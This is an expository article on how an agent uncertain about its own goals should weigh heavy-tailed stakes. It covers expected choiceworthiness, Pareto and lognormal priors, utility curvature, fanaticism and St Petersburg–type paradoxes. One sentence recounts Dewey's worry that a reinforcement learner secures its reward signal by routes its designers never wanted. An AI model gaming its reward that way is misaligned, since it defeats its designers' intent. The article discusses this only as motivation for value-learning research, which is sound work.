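# Heavy-tailed uncertainty about an agent's goals, and how the curvature of its utility function changes the result

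## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own goal?

An agent is uncertain about its own goal when it gives some probability to each of several rival accounts of what it should pursue. Philosophers call the human case moral uncertainty. In AI research, this uncertainty arises when designers leave a system's goal open and let the system work it out from evidence. In both cases the agent has to act before it knows which goal is right, and it usually does so by averaging over the candidates, weighted by probability. That average can be very sensitive to candidates the agent considers almost certainly wrong, if enough is at stake under them.

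Suppose an agent is told to promote welfare but not whose welfare counts. Perhaps only people count, or perhaps insects do too, or even far simpler systems such as single cells. Each wider definition multiplies the number of beings that count. The agent can fund only one project, and each project would give one unit of welfare to every member of one group. This example uses illustrative numbers of ten billion people, 10¹⁹ insects and 10³⁰ simple systems.

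| Who counts | Credence | Project for people | Project for insects | Project for simple systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people | 0.95 | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| People and insects | 0.049 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| People, insects and simple systems | 0.001 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10³⁰ |
| Credence-weighted average | | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 10²⁷ |

The agent is 99.9% sure that the project for simple systems achieves nothing of value, yet that project's average value is still two billion times that of the next best. The agent's credence in the widest definition would have to drop below about one in two trillion before the project for insects ranked first.

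The agent already knows how many insects there are, so counting them more carefully wouldn't help. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with a more everyday case of the same kind. Alice has £20 and knows exactly what it would achieve if she spent it on malaria nets, but she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she has to give it away.

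### The model and its two sources

Call each candidate a goal hypothesis. Hypothesis $i$ comes with a credence $p_i$, the agent's probability that this is the right account, and a value function $v_i$, which gives a number $v_i(a)$ for every option $a$. The credences together make up the agent's prior over goals. The rule is to choose the option with the highest

$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \, v_i(a).$$

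To separate the size of these numbers from the ranking behind them, we can write $v_i(a) = s_i \, x_i(a)$, where $x_i(a)$ is how much the option achieves by the hypothesis's own measure and $s_i$ is the hypothesis's stakes, on a scale common to all hypotheses. Where such a scale could come from is a separate problem. Stakes and credence enter the sum only as the product $p_i s_i$, so a thousand times the stakes makes up for a thousandth of the credence. An amplification of a hypothesis multiplies $s_i$ by a constant greater than 1 and keeps $x_i$ the same, so the amplified hypothesis ranks every option as the original does.

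Moral philosophers call this rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and the winner's family 10. The winner has credence 0.6 in a family-centred view, on which the charity scores 40 and the family 60. Weighted by credence, the averages are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family, so the rule recommends the charity even though the winner thinks the family is probably the right choice.

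An agent could act on the most probable moral view instead of averaging over all of them. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, remarked that people often treated averaging as the default but had offered little positive argument for it. The main argument since then, which MacAskill and colleagues repeat in their book, is by analogy with ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether it will rain. The analogy can extend to necessary truths. The thousandth digit of π is necessary, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it's a 7. So even if moral truths are necessary, that alone doesn't make uncertainty about them a special case.

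Acting on one's favourite theory can also make the advice depend on how theories are divided. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a non-consequentialist view would follow utilitarianism and, say, kill one person to save ten. If she then notices that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different forms, and gives each 30% credence, the non-consequentialist view becomes her favourite and the advice reverses. Averaging avoids this problem because splitting a hypothesis in two leaves the sum unchanged.

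Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, arrived at much the same sum from the AI side. Dewey's worry was that a reinforcement learner, which maximizes a reward signal, has no goal beyond that signal and will secure it by whatever route works, including routes its designers never wanted. Giving the agent a fixed utility function removes the dependence on reward, but then somebody has to write down the right function in advance. Dewey's alternative is an agent with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on what the agent has observed. If $h$ stands for a complete history of actions and observations, the agent picks the action that maximizes

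$$\sum_h P(h \mid \text{past, action}) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

The sum on the left handles ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. The sum on the right is the credence-weighted average from before, with $U$ in place of $v_i$. The credences now respond to evidence, which is the point of the design. But the formula adds raw utilities from different functions, so a function with very large values counts for more, with no limit on how much more.

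For years researchers built agents of roughly this kind only in toy settings, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant that helps a player build a house in a Minecraft-like world without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A simulated player finished 79.8% of the house in 158 actions with the assistant's help, and 70.8% in 200 actions alone. The number of possible goals causes no trouble here because the stakes are all alike. Under every plan a correct block earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and the grid has 1,100 cells, so no plan can be worth more than about 2,200 points (breaking and replacing every block). Trouble comes from a wide spread in stakes, which a large set of possible goals need not have.

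### Tails

To measure that spread, let $S$ be the stakes of a goal hypothesis drawn at random according to the agent's credences. Then $P(S > x)$ is the total credence the agent gives to goals with stakes above $x$. The distribution has a heavy tail if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines this formally as the condition that, for every $t > 0$, $e^{tx} P(S > x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ grows.

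Power laws are the most important heavy tails. In the definition that Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use,

$$P(S > x) = \frac{L(x)}{x^{\alpha}},$$

where $L$ is a function that varies so slowly that it hardly matters far out. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The Pareto distribution is the pure case, with $P(S > x) = (\theta/x)^{\alpha}$ above some minimum $\theta$. Its mean is infinite when $\alpha \le 1$ and its variance when $\alpha \le 2$.

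The table compares some common distributions, each with a median of 1. (The normal is the absolute value of a normal variable, since stakes are positive, and the lognormal has a standard deviation of 1 in natural logs.)

| Distribution | Tail falls roughly as | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Heavy tail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $e^{-cx^2}$ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰ | No |
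| Exponential | $e^{-cx}$ | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | No |
| Lognormal | $e^{-c(\ln x)^2}$ | 0.011 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes, but every moment is finite |
| Pareto, α = 2 | $x^{-2}$ | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes, infinite variance |
| Pareto, α = 1 | $x^{-1}$ | 0.05 | 0.005 | Yes, infinite mean |

The lognormal is more likely than the Pareto with index 2 to exceed ten times the median, but much less likely to exceed a hundred times the median. Heaviness depends on how a distribution behaves at extreme values, and moderate values can be a poor guide to that.

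In the welfare example, the agent's credence falls by a factor of 50 (from 0.05 to 0.001) while the stakes rise by eleven orders of magnitude, which gives an extremely heavy tail, with an index of about 0.15. If the index were 1, credence would fall tenfold for each tenfold increase in stakes, and the widest definition would get a credence of 10⁻²⁰ rather than 0.001.

Tail indices near or below 1 have been estimated from real data. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyberattacks. But nobody can sample goals to estimate an index for them. The index of a prior over goals describes how the agent spreads its credence, and people can reasonably disagree about how it should do so.

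### The shape of the utility function

So far utility has been linear, so a gain of 2,000 has counted for twice as much as a gain of 1,000. Under a concave function each further unit adds less utility, and under a convex function each further unit adds more. A bounded function stays between a floor and a ceiling. The logarithm is concave but has no ceiling, because every doubling adds the same amount.

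An agent with a curved utility function can maximize expected utility without maximizing expected value. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, illustrates this with a choice between $49 for certain and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. An agent that maximizes expected dollars has to take the toss. An agent that maximizes expected utility may take the $49, because its utility can be any increasing function of dollars, and the curvature of that function represents its attitude to risk. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out that the standard axioms don't constrain this attitude, even toward goods like happy lives. But if an agent must maximize expected value, and value is linear in lives, then it has to be risk-neutral about lives.

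Economists often work with a family of curves that has a single parameter, gamma, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. For positive amounts $x$,

$$u_\gamma(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u_1(x) = \ln x.$$

The value of one more unit is $x^{-\gamma}$, so doubling the amount $x$ that one has divides the value of the next unit by $2^{\gamma}$. This factor is the same at every level of $x$, which is what "constant" means in the family's full name, constant relative risk aversion. Utility is convex when $\gamma$ is negative and linear when $\gamma$ is 0. When $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, utility is concave and grows without limit. It is the logarithm when $\gamma$ is 1, and it stays below $1/(\gamma - 1)$ when $\gamma$ is greater than 1. When $\gamma$ is 1 or more, utility goes to minus infinity as $x$ approaches zero.

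An agent with linear utility values an even chance of 100 or 10,000 as much as 5,050 for certain. The equivalent certain amount falls to 3,025 when gamma is 0.5, 1,000 when utility is logarithmic, and 198 when gamma is 2.

A concave utility function doesn't guarantee finite expected utility. The St Petersburg lottery pays $2^n$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$, so its expected payoff is infinite. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility as a solution, which makes the lottery worth a modest sum (four dollars, for a player with no other wealth). But as Chen and Wang note, it's easy to design a lottery whose expected logarithmic utility is also infinite. One example pays $e^{2^n}$ dollars with probability $2^{-n}$.

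### Inner and outer curvature

There are two places in the calculation where one can bend the function, and they have very different effects. Inner curvature sits inside a goal hypothesis. By the hypothesis's own lights, achieving more matters less and less:

$$v_i(a) = s_i \, f_i(x_i(a)), \quad f_i \text{ concave}$$
$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \, v_i(a)$$

Outer curvature is the agent's aversion to risk across hypotheses. It leaves each value function alone and bends the result on the common scale, before averaging:

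$$v_i(a) = s_i \, x_i(a)$$
$$V(a) = \sum_i p_i \, g(v_i(a)), \quad g \text{ concave}$$

When the stakes of one hypothesis are multiplied by a million, the effect on its term in the sum depends on whether the curvature is inner or outer. With inner curvature, the term also grows a million times, whatever the shape of $f_i$, because the stakes multiply the output of $f_i$. With outer curvature, the term grows only a thousand times if $g$ is a square root. If $g$ has a ceiling, the term can never exceed the hypothesis's credence times that ceiling.

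Baker treats both moves, though not under these names. In one of Baker's examples, an agent has credence 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which the first option scores 10 and the second scores 5. The remaining 0.00001 goes to a fanatical theory, on which the scores are 5 and 1,000,000. Plain averaging gives about 10 and 15, so the second option wins. Baker then applies outer curvature by passing every score through a curve that levels off at 100. The averages become 9.97 and 5, and the first option wins. Curving the fanatical theory's own value function might have changed nothing, because that function can flatten out completely and still have its ceiling at a million on the common scale.

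Inner curvature is part of the goal itself. An agent that adds diminishing returns to a goal with linear value has made a new hypothesis about its goal, and the linear hypothesis keeps whatever credence it deserves. Baker raises this objection to simply assuming that every moral theory has a bounded scale. Outer curvature avoids the problem, but it needs a defence as an attitude to moral risk. MacAskill and colleagues use the risk-neutral version for simplicity and say they are open to a risk-averse one.

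*Decision under normative uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) showed that when an agent is uncertain about both facts and values, "maximize expected value" can refer to several rules with different attitudes to risk. According to a Paris School of Economics summary of research on this question, the familiar method of averaging over valuations can lead to choices that aren't risk-averse, even when the agent is certain that the correct valuation is risk-averse.

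### Optimization pressure, swamping and fanaticism

Credence is a bad guide to how much a goal hypothesis influences what an agent does. From here on, "optimization pressure" means a direct measure of that influence. It is a goal's share of the agent's effort when the agent can divide effort among goals, and the goal's share of the marginal gain in expected utility when a single action serves several goals at once. In the welfare example, the widest definition has 0.1% of the credence but gets all of the effort. Kwa and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, to describe how errors in a learned reward can draw optimization away from what the designers wanted.

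Swamping happens when a goal hypothesis with low credence determines the choice because its stakes are so large. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One room holds a collapsed person, and the other has an even chance of holding four residents. On a utilitarian view, with credence 0.99, the uncertain room is slightly better (−1 against −2). On a duty-based view, with credence 0.01, it is far worse (−10,000 against −1,000). The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the uncertain room and −11.98 for the other, so the robot goes to the collapsed person. It would make the same choice as long as its credence in the duty-based view was above about one in nine thousand.

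Swamping does not require infinite stakes. Makins distinguishes it from the problem of infinite values on opposite sides, which leave the average undefined. Swamping produces a definite answer, but one that most people find absurd.

Fanaticism is the preference for a large enough gain over any sure modest good, however small the chance of the gain. It can arise from uncertainty about facts even when an agent is certain of its goal, as when a mugger promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet. Philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is irrational, but an agent that maximizes a linear average must be fanatical if the possible stakes have no upper limit.

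## How much of the expected value comes from the extreme tail of the prior?

Take an option that achieves exactly one unit under every goal hypothesis, by that hypothesis's own measure. On the shared scale the option is worth $S$, the stakes, so its expected value depends only on how the agent spreads its credence over stakes. Suppose that $S$ follows a Pareto law with index $\alpha$ and a minimum of 1, which puts a credence of $s^{-\alpha}$ above any level $s$. Suppose also that the agent applies outer curvature in the form of a power, so that stakes of $s$ count as $s^{\beta}$. Linear utility is $\beta = 1$ and square-root utility is $\beta = 1/2$. (In the gamma family, $\beta$ is $1 - \gamma$.) Expected utility is then

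$$E[S^{\beta}] = \int_1^\infty s^{\beta} \, \alpha s^{-\alpha-1} \, ds = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta} \quad \text{if } \beta < \alpha,$$

and it is infinite if $\beta \ge \alpha$. If we start the integral at a threshold $M$ instead of 1, and divide by the total, we get the share of expected utility that comes from stakes above $M$:

$$\text{share above } M = M^{-(\alpha - \beta)}.$$

The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determines how much the tail matters. With a gap of 0.1, stakes between 1 and 10 contribute 21% of the expected utility, stakes between 10 and 100 contribute 16%, and each further factor of ten contributes about four fifths as much as the one before. The table gives the results for an index of 1.1.

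| Utility of stakes $s$ | Expected utility | Share from stakes above 1,000 | Share from stakes above 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, $s$ | 11 | 50% | 25% |
| Square root, $\sqrt{s}$ | 1.83 | 1.6% | 0.025% |
| Logarithmic, $\ln s$ | 0.91 | 0.43% | 0.0004% |
| Bounded, $1 - 1/s$ | 0.48 | 0.11% | 0.00005% |
| *Credence, for comparison* | | *0.05%* | *0.000025%* |

Under linear utility, the top 0.05% of the prior accounts for half of the expected value. For a power utility with exponent $\beta$, the tail's share of expected value is $M^{\beta}$ times its credence, which here is 1,000 times for linear utility and 32 times for the square root. For logarithmic utility, the same integral gives a share of $M^{-\alpha}(1 + \alpha \ln M)$, or 8.6 times the credence. (Shares depend on where utility is zero, and the logarithm is zero at the minimum stakes of 1.) Under the bounded function, the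 share is never more than 2.1 times the credence, so the tail's influence is roughly in line with its credence.

These numbers are very sensitive to the index. With linear utility, the share from stakes above 1,000 is 93% if the index is 1.01, 3% if it is 1.5 and 0.1% if it is 2. In the earlier welfare example, with people, insects and simple systems, the index was only about 0.15, so square-root utility isn't nearly enough to change the choice. The project for simple systems still scores $0.001 \times 10^{15} = 10^{12}$, against about $1.6 \times 10^8$ for the insects, and it ranks first until the power in the utility function drops below 0.15.

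### Estimating the tail's share

The same formula describes the concentration of wealth. In *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, Taleb and Douady (2014) derived that the top fraction $q$ of a Pareto distribution with index $\alpha$ holds a share $q^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ of the total. With an index of 1.1, the top 1% hold 66%. Raising a Pareto variable to the power $\beta$ changes its index from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/\beta$, so the formula also applies to curved utility. Under square-root utility, the index rises to 2.2, and the 1% of the prior with the highest stakes carries only 8% of the expected utility.

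Taleb and Douady found that samples understate concentration. When the true share of the top 1% was 66%, samples of a thousand draws gave 41% on average, and even samples of 100 million gave only 61%. An agent that approximates its prior over goals by sampling a manageable number of hypotheses would probably underestimate how much the tail matters, because most samples miss the rare hypotheses that account for much of the value.

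Uncertainty about the index also raises the share. The top 1% hold 46% of the expected value if the index is 1.2, 22% if it is 1.5 and 13% if it is 1.8. If 1.2 and 1.8 are equally likely, the average of their two shares is 30%, which is higher than the 22% at the midpoint of 1.5. Taleb and Douady showed that the top 1%'s share in such a mixture is at least that average if the two distributions have the same mean.

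If the index is at or below $\beta$, the expectation is infinite. Real stakes must have some upper limit, so one could make the expectation finite by capping the distribution. Chen and Wang acknowledge this option but warn that such corrections can give varying or misleading results. With an index of 0.5 and linear utility, about 68% of the expected value comes from stakes within a factor of ten of the cap, wherever the cap is. Raising the cap a hundredfold raises the expected value about tenfold, so the result mostly reflects the choice of cap.

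An infinite mean doesn't require an unusual prior either. Chen and Wang point out that if $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $1/U$ has an infinite mean. It is a Pareto variable with an index of 1. An agent could get this tail if it measures stakes as a ratio to a benchmark, such as the value of one happy human life, and thinks the benchmark is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 on some other scale.

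### The lognormal case

People who estimate stakes by multiplying rough guesses often use a lognormal distribution, under which the logarithm of the stakes is normal. If the median is 1 and the standard deviation of the logarithm is $\sigma$, then

$$E[S^{\beta}] = e^{\beta^2 \sigma^2 / 2},$$

which is finite for every power. There is no threshold like $\beta = \alpha$. But weighting each hypothesis by its utility moves the whole bell curve of $\ln S$ to the right by $\beta\sigma^2$, so half of the expected utility comes from stakes above $e^{\beta\sigma^2}$.

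| σ | One standard deviation is a factor of | Linear: half of expected utility lies above | Credence above that level | Square root: half lies above | Credence above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 16% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 55 | 2.3% | 7.4 | 16% |
| 3 | 20 | 8,100 | 0.13% | 90 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 150 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00003% | 270,000 | 0.6% |

The shift grows with the variance, so it increases quickly with $\sigma$. At a $\sigma$ of about 3.3, a lognormal prior concentrates expected value about as strongly as the Pareto prior with index 1.1. Under linear utility, half of the value in both cases comes from the top 0.05% of the credence. Because its moments are finite, a wide lognormal prior gives the agent a well-defined expected value, but most of that value still comes from hypotheses the agent considers very unlikely.

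The finite answer also depends on the exact shape of the prior's tail. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, studied a climate-economy model in which output is multiplied by a random shock, the exponential of a random error. The shock has a mean of 1 if the error is normal, but an infinite mean if the error has a Student distribution, which looks like a normal but has power-law tails. In one of their comparisons, the chance that the shock lies between 0.5 and 2 is 97.8% for the normal and 97.2% for a Student distribution with ten degrees of freedom. An agent would find it hard to tell these apart by introspection, and it has little else to go on when forming a prior over its goals. If the logarithm of the stakes has a Student distribution, the prior has a heavier tail than any power law, and no positive power of $S$ has a finite expectation.

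### Products of uncertain factors

Stakes are often a product of uncertain factors. For example, an agent might multiply the number of beings that count by how much each can gain and how long the gain lasts. Nair, Wierman and Zwart note in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that heavy tails are even more likely to emerge from products than from sums.

Moderate uncertainty about several independent factors can produce a heavy tail because the variances of their logarithms add. Nine independent factors, each lognormal with a $\sigma$ of 1, multiply to a lognormal with a $\sigma$ of 3. Being off by a factor of 2.7 on any one of them would seem unremarkable, but the top 0.13% of the combined prior contributes half of the expected value.

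If one of the factors has a power-law tail, a result called Breiman's lemma applies. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states it for two independent, non-negative variables $R$ and $Z$. Suppose that $R$ has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, and that $Z$ is tamer, in the sense that $E[Z^{\alpha+\varepsilon}]$ is finite for some $\varepsilon > 0$. Then the product also has index $\alpha$, and for large $x$

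$$P(RZ > x) \approx E[Z^{\alpha}] \, P(R > x).$$

When $Z$ equals $z$, the product exceeds $x$ if $R$ exceeds $x/z$. For a power law, this is about $z^{\alpha}$ times as likely as $R$ exceeding $x$, and averaging over $z$ gives the formula. The extra moment condition ensures that $Z$ is rarely large enough to push the product above $x$ without a large $R$. *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) uses the same argument to prove a weaker version, in which an upper bound on the tail of $R$ gives an upper bound on the tail of the product.

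The factor with the heavier tail therefore determines how fast the product's tail falls off, and the other factor only multiplies the tail probability by a constant. If $R$ is Pareto with an index of 1.1 and $Z$ is lognormal with a median of 1 and a $\sigma$ of 1, the constant is 1.8. Learning $Z$ exactly would change the constant but leave the index at 1.1. An agent that wants to know whether the tail dominates should study the factor with the heaviest tail, even if it could learn more about the others.

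Two factors can also have equally heavy tails. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) records that the product of two independent factors with the same index keeps that index, but the product's tail is noticeably thicker. For two Pareto factors with an index of 1.1, the chance that the product exceeds 1,000 is 0.43%, compared with 0.05% for one factor. Under linear utility, stakes above 1,000 account for 85% of the expected value, up from 50% with one factor.

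### Why inner curvature leaves heavy-tailed stakes alone

Breiman's lemma also explains why the place of the curvature matters so much. Up to now the option has achieved one unit under every hypothesis. Let it achieve an uncertain amount $X$ instead, with diminishing returns inside the goal, so that its value is $S f(X)$. If $f$ is bounded, $f(X)$ is as tame as a factor can be, and the value has exactly the tail index of the stakes. If $X$ is independent of $S$, the expectation splits:

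$$E[S f(X)] = E[S] \, E[f(X)].$$

When $E[S]$ is infinite, no choice of $f$ makes the expected value finite, except one that makes the option worthless. If $E[S]$ is finite, the tail's share of the expected value doesn't depend on $f$, because $E[f(X)]$ cancels. With a tail index of 1.1, for example, stakes above 1,000 carry 50% of the expected value whether $f$ is linear, logarithmic or completely flat above some level.

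Inner curvature can make the expected value finite when the heavy tail is in $X$. Suppose the stakes are known and $X$ is Pareto with an index of 0.8. With linear returns the expected value is infinite, but with $f(X) = \sqrt{X}$ it is $0.8/(0.8 - 0.5)$, or about 2.7 times the stakes. The condition for a finite expected value is the same as before, except that it uses the index of the attainable quantity $X$ instead of the index of the stakes.

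So it matters whether a large number describes how much an agent can achieve or how much each unit of achievement is worth. Suppose an agent wants people to flourish but doesn't know how many people will ever live. The number of people is an attainable quantity, so if the goal has diminishing returns in that number, they can limit the tail's contribution to expected value. But if the agent is uncertain how much one flourishing life is worth relative to other things, the large numbers are in $S$, and only outer curvature can reduce their effect.

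*Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) generalizes Breiman's lemma from a single number $Z$ to vectors and other mathematical objects. The vector version fits an agent with several options, because a goal hypothesis assigns a value to each option and its stakes multiply all of those values. If the lists of values are tame and independent of the stakes, the multiplied list as a whole has the same tail index as the stakes.

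### Sums, and the single large term

An agent can't consider infinitely many goals, so suppose it draws a finite number of hypotheses from its prior and weights them equally. The expected value of our one-unit option is then proportional to the sum of their stakes. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes the principle of a single big jump: when a sum of heavy-tailed variables is large, it is most likely because one term is large.

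When tails are light, a large total is less likely to come mostly from one term. If two independent exponential variables add up to a large total, every split of that total is equally likely, so there's only a 20% chance that the larger term makes up at least nine tenths of it. For two Pareto variables with an index of 1.1 that add up to 1,000, the chance is about 99%. With many terms and an index below 1, the largest term stays comparable to the whole sum. If the index is 0.5, the ratio of the sum to its largest term averages about two, even with a million terms. Adding more hypotheses doesn't dilute the influence of the most extreme one, because a larger sample also tends to contain a more extreme hypothesis.

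The principle needs some independence between the terms. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives a counterexample in which the two variables are always equal, so a large sum always has two large terms. Goal hypotheses can easily be related in a similar way. If an agent's draw includes five slightly different versions of the view that insects count, their stakes will probably be large together or small together. Then a family of similar hypotheses dominates the sum, which for practical purposes is not much better than one hypothesis dominating it.

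### The St Petersburg game and Menger's construction

The St Petersburg game is this problem with $\alpha = \beta$. Doubling the prize halves the chance of winning at least that much, which corresponds to a tail index of 1. Each of the infinitely many prizes adds $2^n \times 2^{-n} = 1$ to the expected payoff.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. In 1728, ten years before Daniel Bernoulli published the logarithmic solution, Gabriel Cramér proposed that utility is the square root of the amount of money. In Cramér's version, the prizes start at one coin, and this utility function makes the game worth about 2.9 coins. Cramér also suggested a ceiling on utility, arguing that twenty million coins are of no more use to a sensible person than ten million.

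Cramér's square root works because 1/2 is less than 1. Pap (2007), in *The accuracy of merging approximation in generalized St. Petersburg games*, gives the general rule for a family of such games with tail index $\alpha$. If the coin ends the game on each toss with probability $p$, and $q = 1 - p$, the prize for a game that ends on toss $k$ is $q^{-k/\alpha}$, and

$$E[X^{\beta}] = \frac{p}{q^{\beta/\alpha} - q} \quad \text{for } 0 < \beta < \alpha.$$

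The formula has a different form from $\alpha/(\alpha - \beta)$, but it also diverges when $\beta$ reaches $\alpha$. The games differ from Pareto variables because their prizes increase in discrete steps. *Tail probabilities of St. Petersburg sums, trimmed sums, and their limit* (2015) shows that the games fall outside the class of distributions to which the strict form of the single-big-jump principle applies. The steps don't affect whether an expectation is finite.

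Could a sufficiently concave function solve the problem for good? In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger argued that it couldn't, unless the function is bounded. Suppose that $u$ has no ceiling. Then for every $n$ there is some prize $x_n$ with $u(x_n) \ge 2^n$. A gamble that pays $x_n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ has an expected utility of at least

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n} \cdot 2^n = 1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots = \infty.$$

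More curvature just means the prizes have to grow faster. Menger's game against logarithmic utility multiplies the player's wealth by $e^{2^n}$.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argued that Menger's conclusion is wrong because his calculation leaves out the ticket price. Even the worst outcome of Menger's game pays more than six times the player's wealth, so a player can lose only by paying more than that to enter. In Daniel Bernoulli's original formula, the utility lost by buying a ticket also goes to infinity as the price approaches the player's whole wealth. This objection may well matter for how much someone should pay to play, but it doesn't apply to a prior over goals, because the agent pays no entry price for its uncertainty.

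Ikefuji and colleagues state that expected utility is finite for every possible distribution if and only if the utility function is bounded. The alternative is to keep an unbounded function and restrict the distributions. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1975) gives axioms under which the utility function need not be bounded and expected utility is finite for every permitted distribution.

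For an agent that is uncertain about its goal, the restriction would have to apply to the agent's own credences, which is a demanding requirement. The encyclopedia article reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's observation that the St Petersburg paradox is contagious, because any positive credence that someone is really offering the game makes the expected utility infinite. Any positive credence in a low enough tail index has the same effect. Suppose an agent with square-root utility is 99.9% confident that its stakes have an index of 1.1, which alone would give an expected utility of 1.83. If it gives the remaining 0.1% to an index of 0.4, its expected utility is infinite.

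## Can a concave utility function make the problem worse?

Concavity reduces the weight of very good outcomes and increases the weight of very bad ones. When gamma is 2, utility is $1 - 1/x$. Raising x from 1 to 1,000 adds just under 1 unit of utility, while lowering it from 1 to 0.001 subtracts 999. An agent that uses a concave utility function to limit the influence of huge gains can end up with an expected utility dominated by the lower tail.

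### The lower-tail condition

Suppose an outcome $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that it falls below $c$ is $c^{\alpha}$. Here $\alpha$ is a tail index for the bad end. The density is $\alpha c^{\alpha-1}$, so

$$E[C^{1-\gamma}] = \int_0^1 c^{1-\gamma}\,\alpha c^{\alpha-1}\,dc = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-(\gamma-1)} \quad \text{if } \gamma - 1 < \alpha.$$

If $\gamma - 1 \ge \alpha$, the integral is infinite and expected utility is minus infinity. This is the upper-tail condition applied to $1/C$, which is a Pareto variable with index $\alpha$. The disutility grows as $(1/C)^{\gamma - 1}$.

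The table uses an index of 1.1, so outcomes below 0.001 have a total chance of 0.05%. Losses are relative to the utility of 1.

| Gamma | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Share of expected loss from outcomes below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.52 | 0.1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.40 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 55% |
| 2.1 or more | 0 | Expected loss is infinite |

At a gamma of 2.1, the agent would swap the gamble for any positive amount, however small.

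If the outcome has power-law tails at both ends, gamma has to satisfy both conditions:

$$1 - \alpha_{\text{upper}} < \gamma < 1 + \alpha_{\text{lower}}.$$

If the tail index is 0.5 at each end, for example, expected utility is finite only when gamma is between 0.5 and 1.5. Heavier tails narrow this range around gamma = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, derived the lower-tail condition to show that a heavy tail makes the expected loss infinite only if the utility function is steep enough for that tail. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, Nordhaus estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for large falls in output per person, and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With an index of 3, expected utility is finite unless gamma is at least 4, which Nordhaus considered higher than people's usual risk aversion. The evidence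 on the most extreme falls is thin, though, because the far end of the data comes entirely from Liberia.

### How learning a variance creates the tail

Economists often assume that the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known variance. As with lognormal stakes, expected utility is then finite for every gamma. But Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that with constant relative risk aversion, small changes in the distribution or in the agent's prior information can determine whether expected utility exists. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2011), in *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty*, note that the competing distributions are often impossible to tell apart with data.

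One of Geweke's cases needs nothing more exotic than a normal distribution whose variance the agent has to learn. Let $Y = \ln C$ be normal with mean 0, and let $h$ be its precision, which is one over the variance. Suppose the agent's beliefs about $h$ follow a gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. Averaging the normal density over those beliefs gives

$$f(y) = \int_0^\infty \sqrt{\frac{h}{2\pi}}\, e^{-hy^2/2} \; \frac{b^a h^{a-1} e^{-bh}}{\Gamma(a)}\, dh \;\propto\; \left(b + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2\right)^{-(a+1/2)}.$$

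This is a Student distribution with $2a$ degrees of freedom. As *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails* (2019) points out, more doubt about the precision means a smaller $a$ and therefore heavier tails. To find expected power utility, the agent has to integrate $e^{-(\gamma-1)y} f(y)$. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the exponential factor grows exponentially as $y$ goes to minus infinity, while $f$ falls only as a power of $y$, so the integral is infinite. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the integral is infinite for the same reason as $y$ goes to plus infinity. Only logarithmic utility, the case $\gamma = 1$, can still have a finite expectation, and it requires only that $Y$ have a finite mean.

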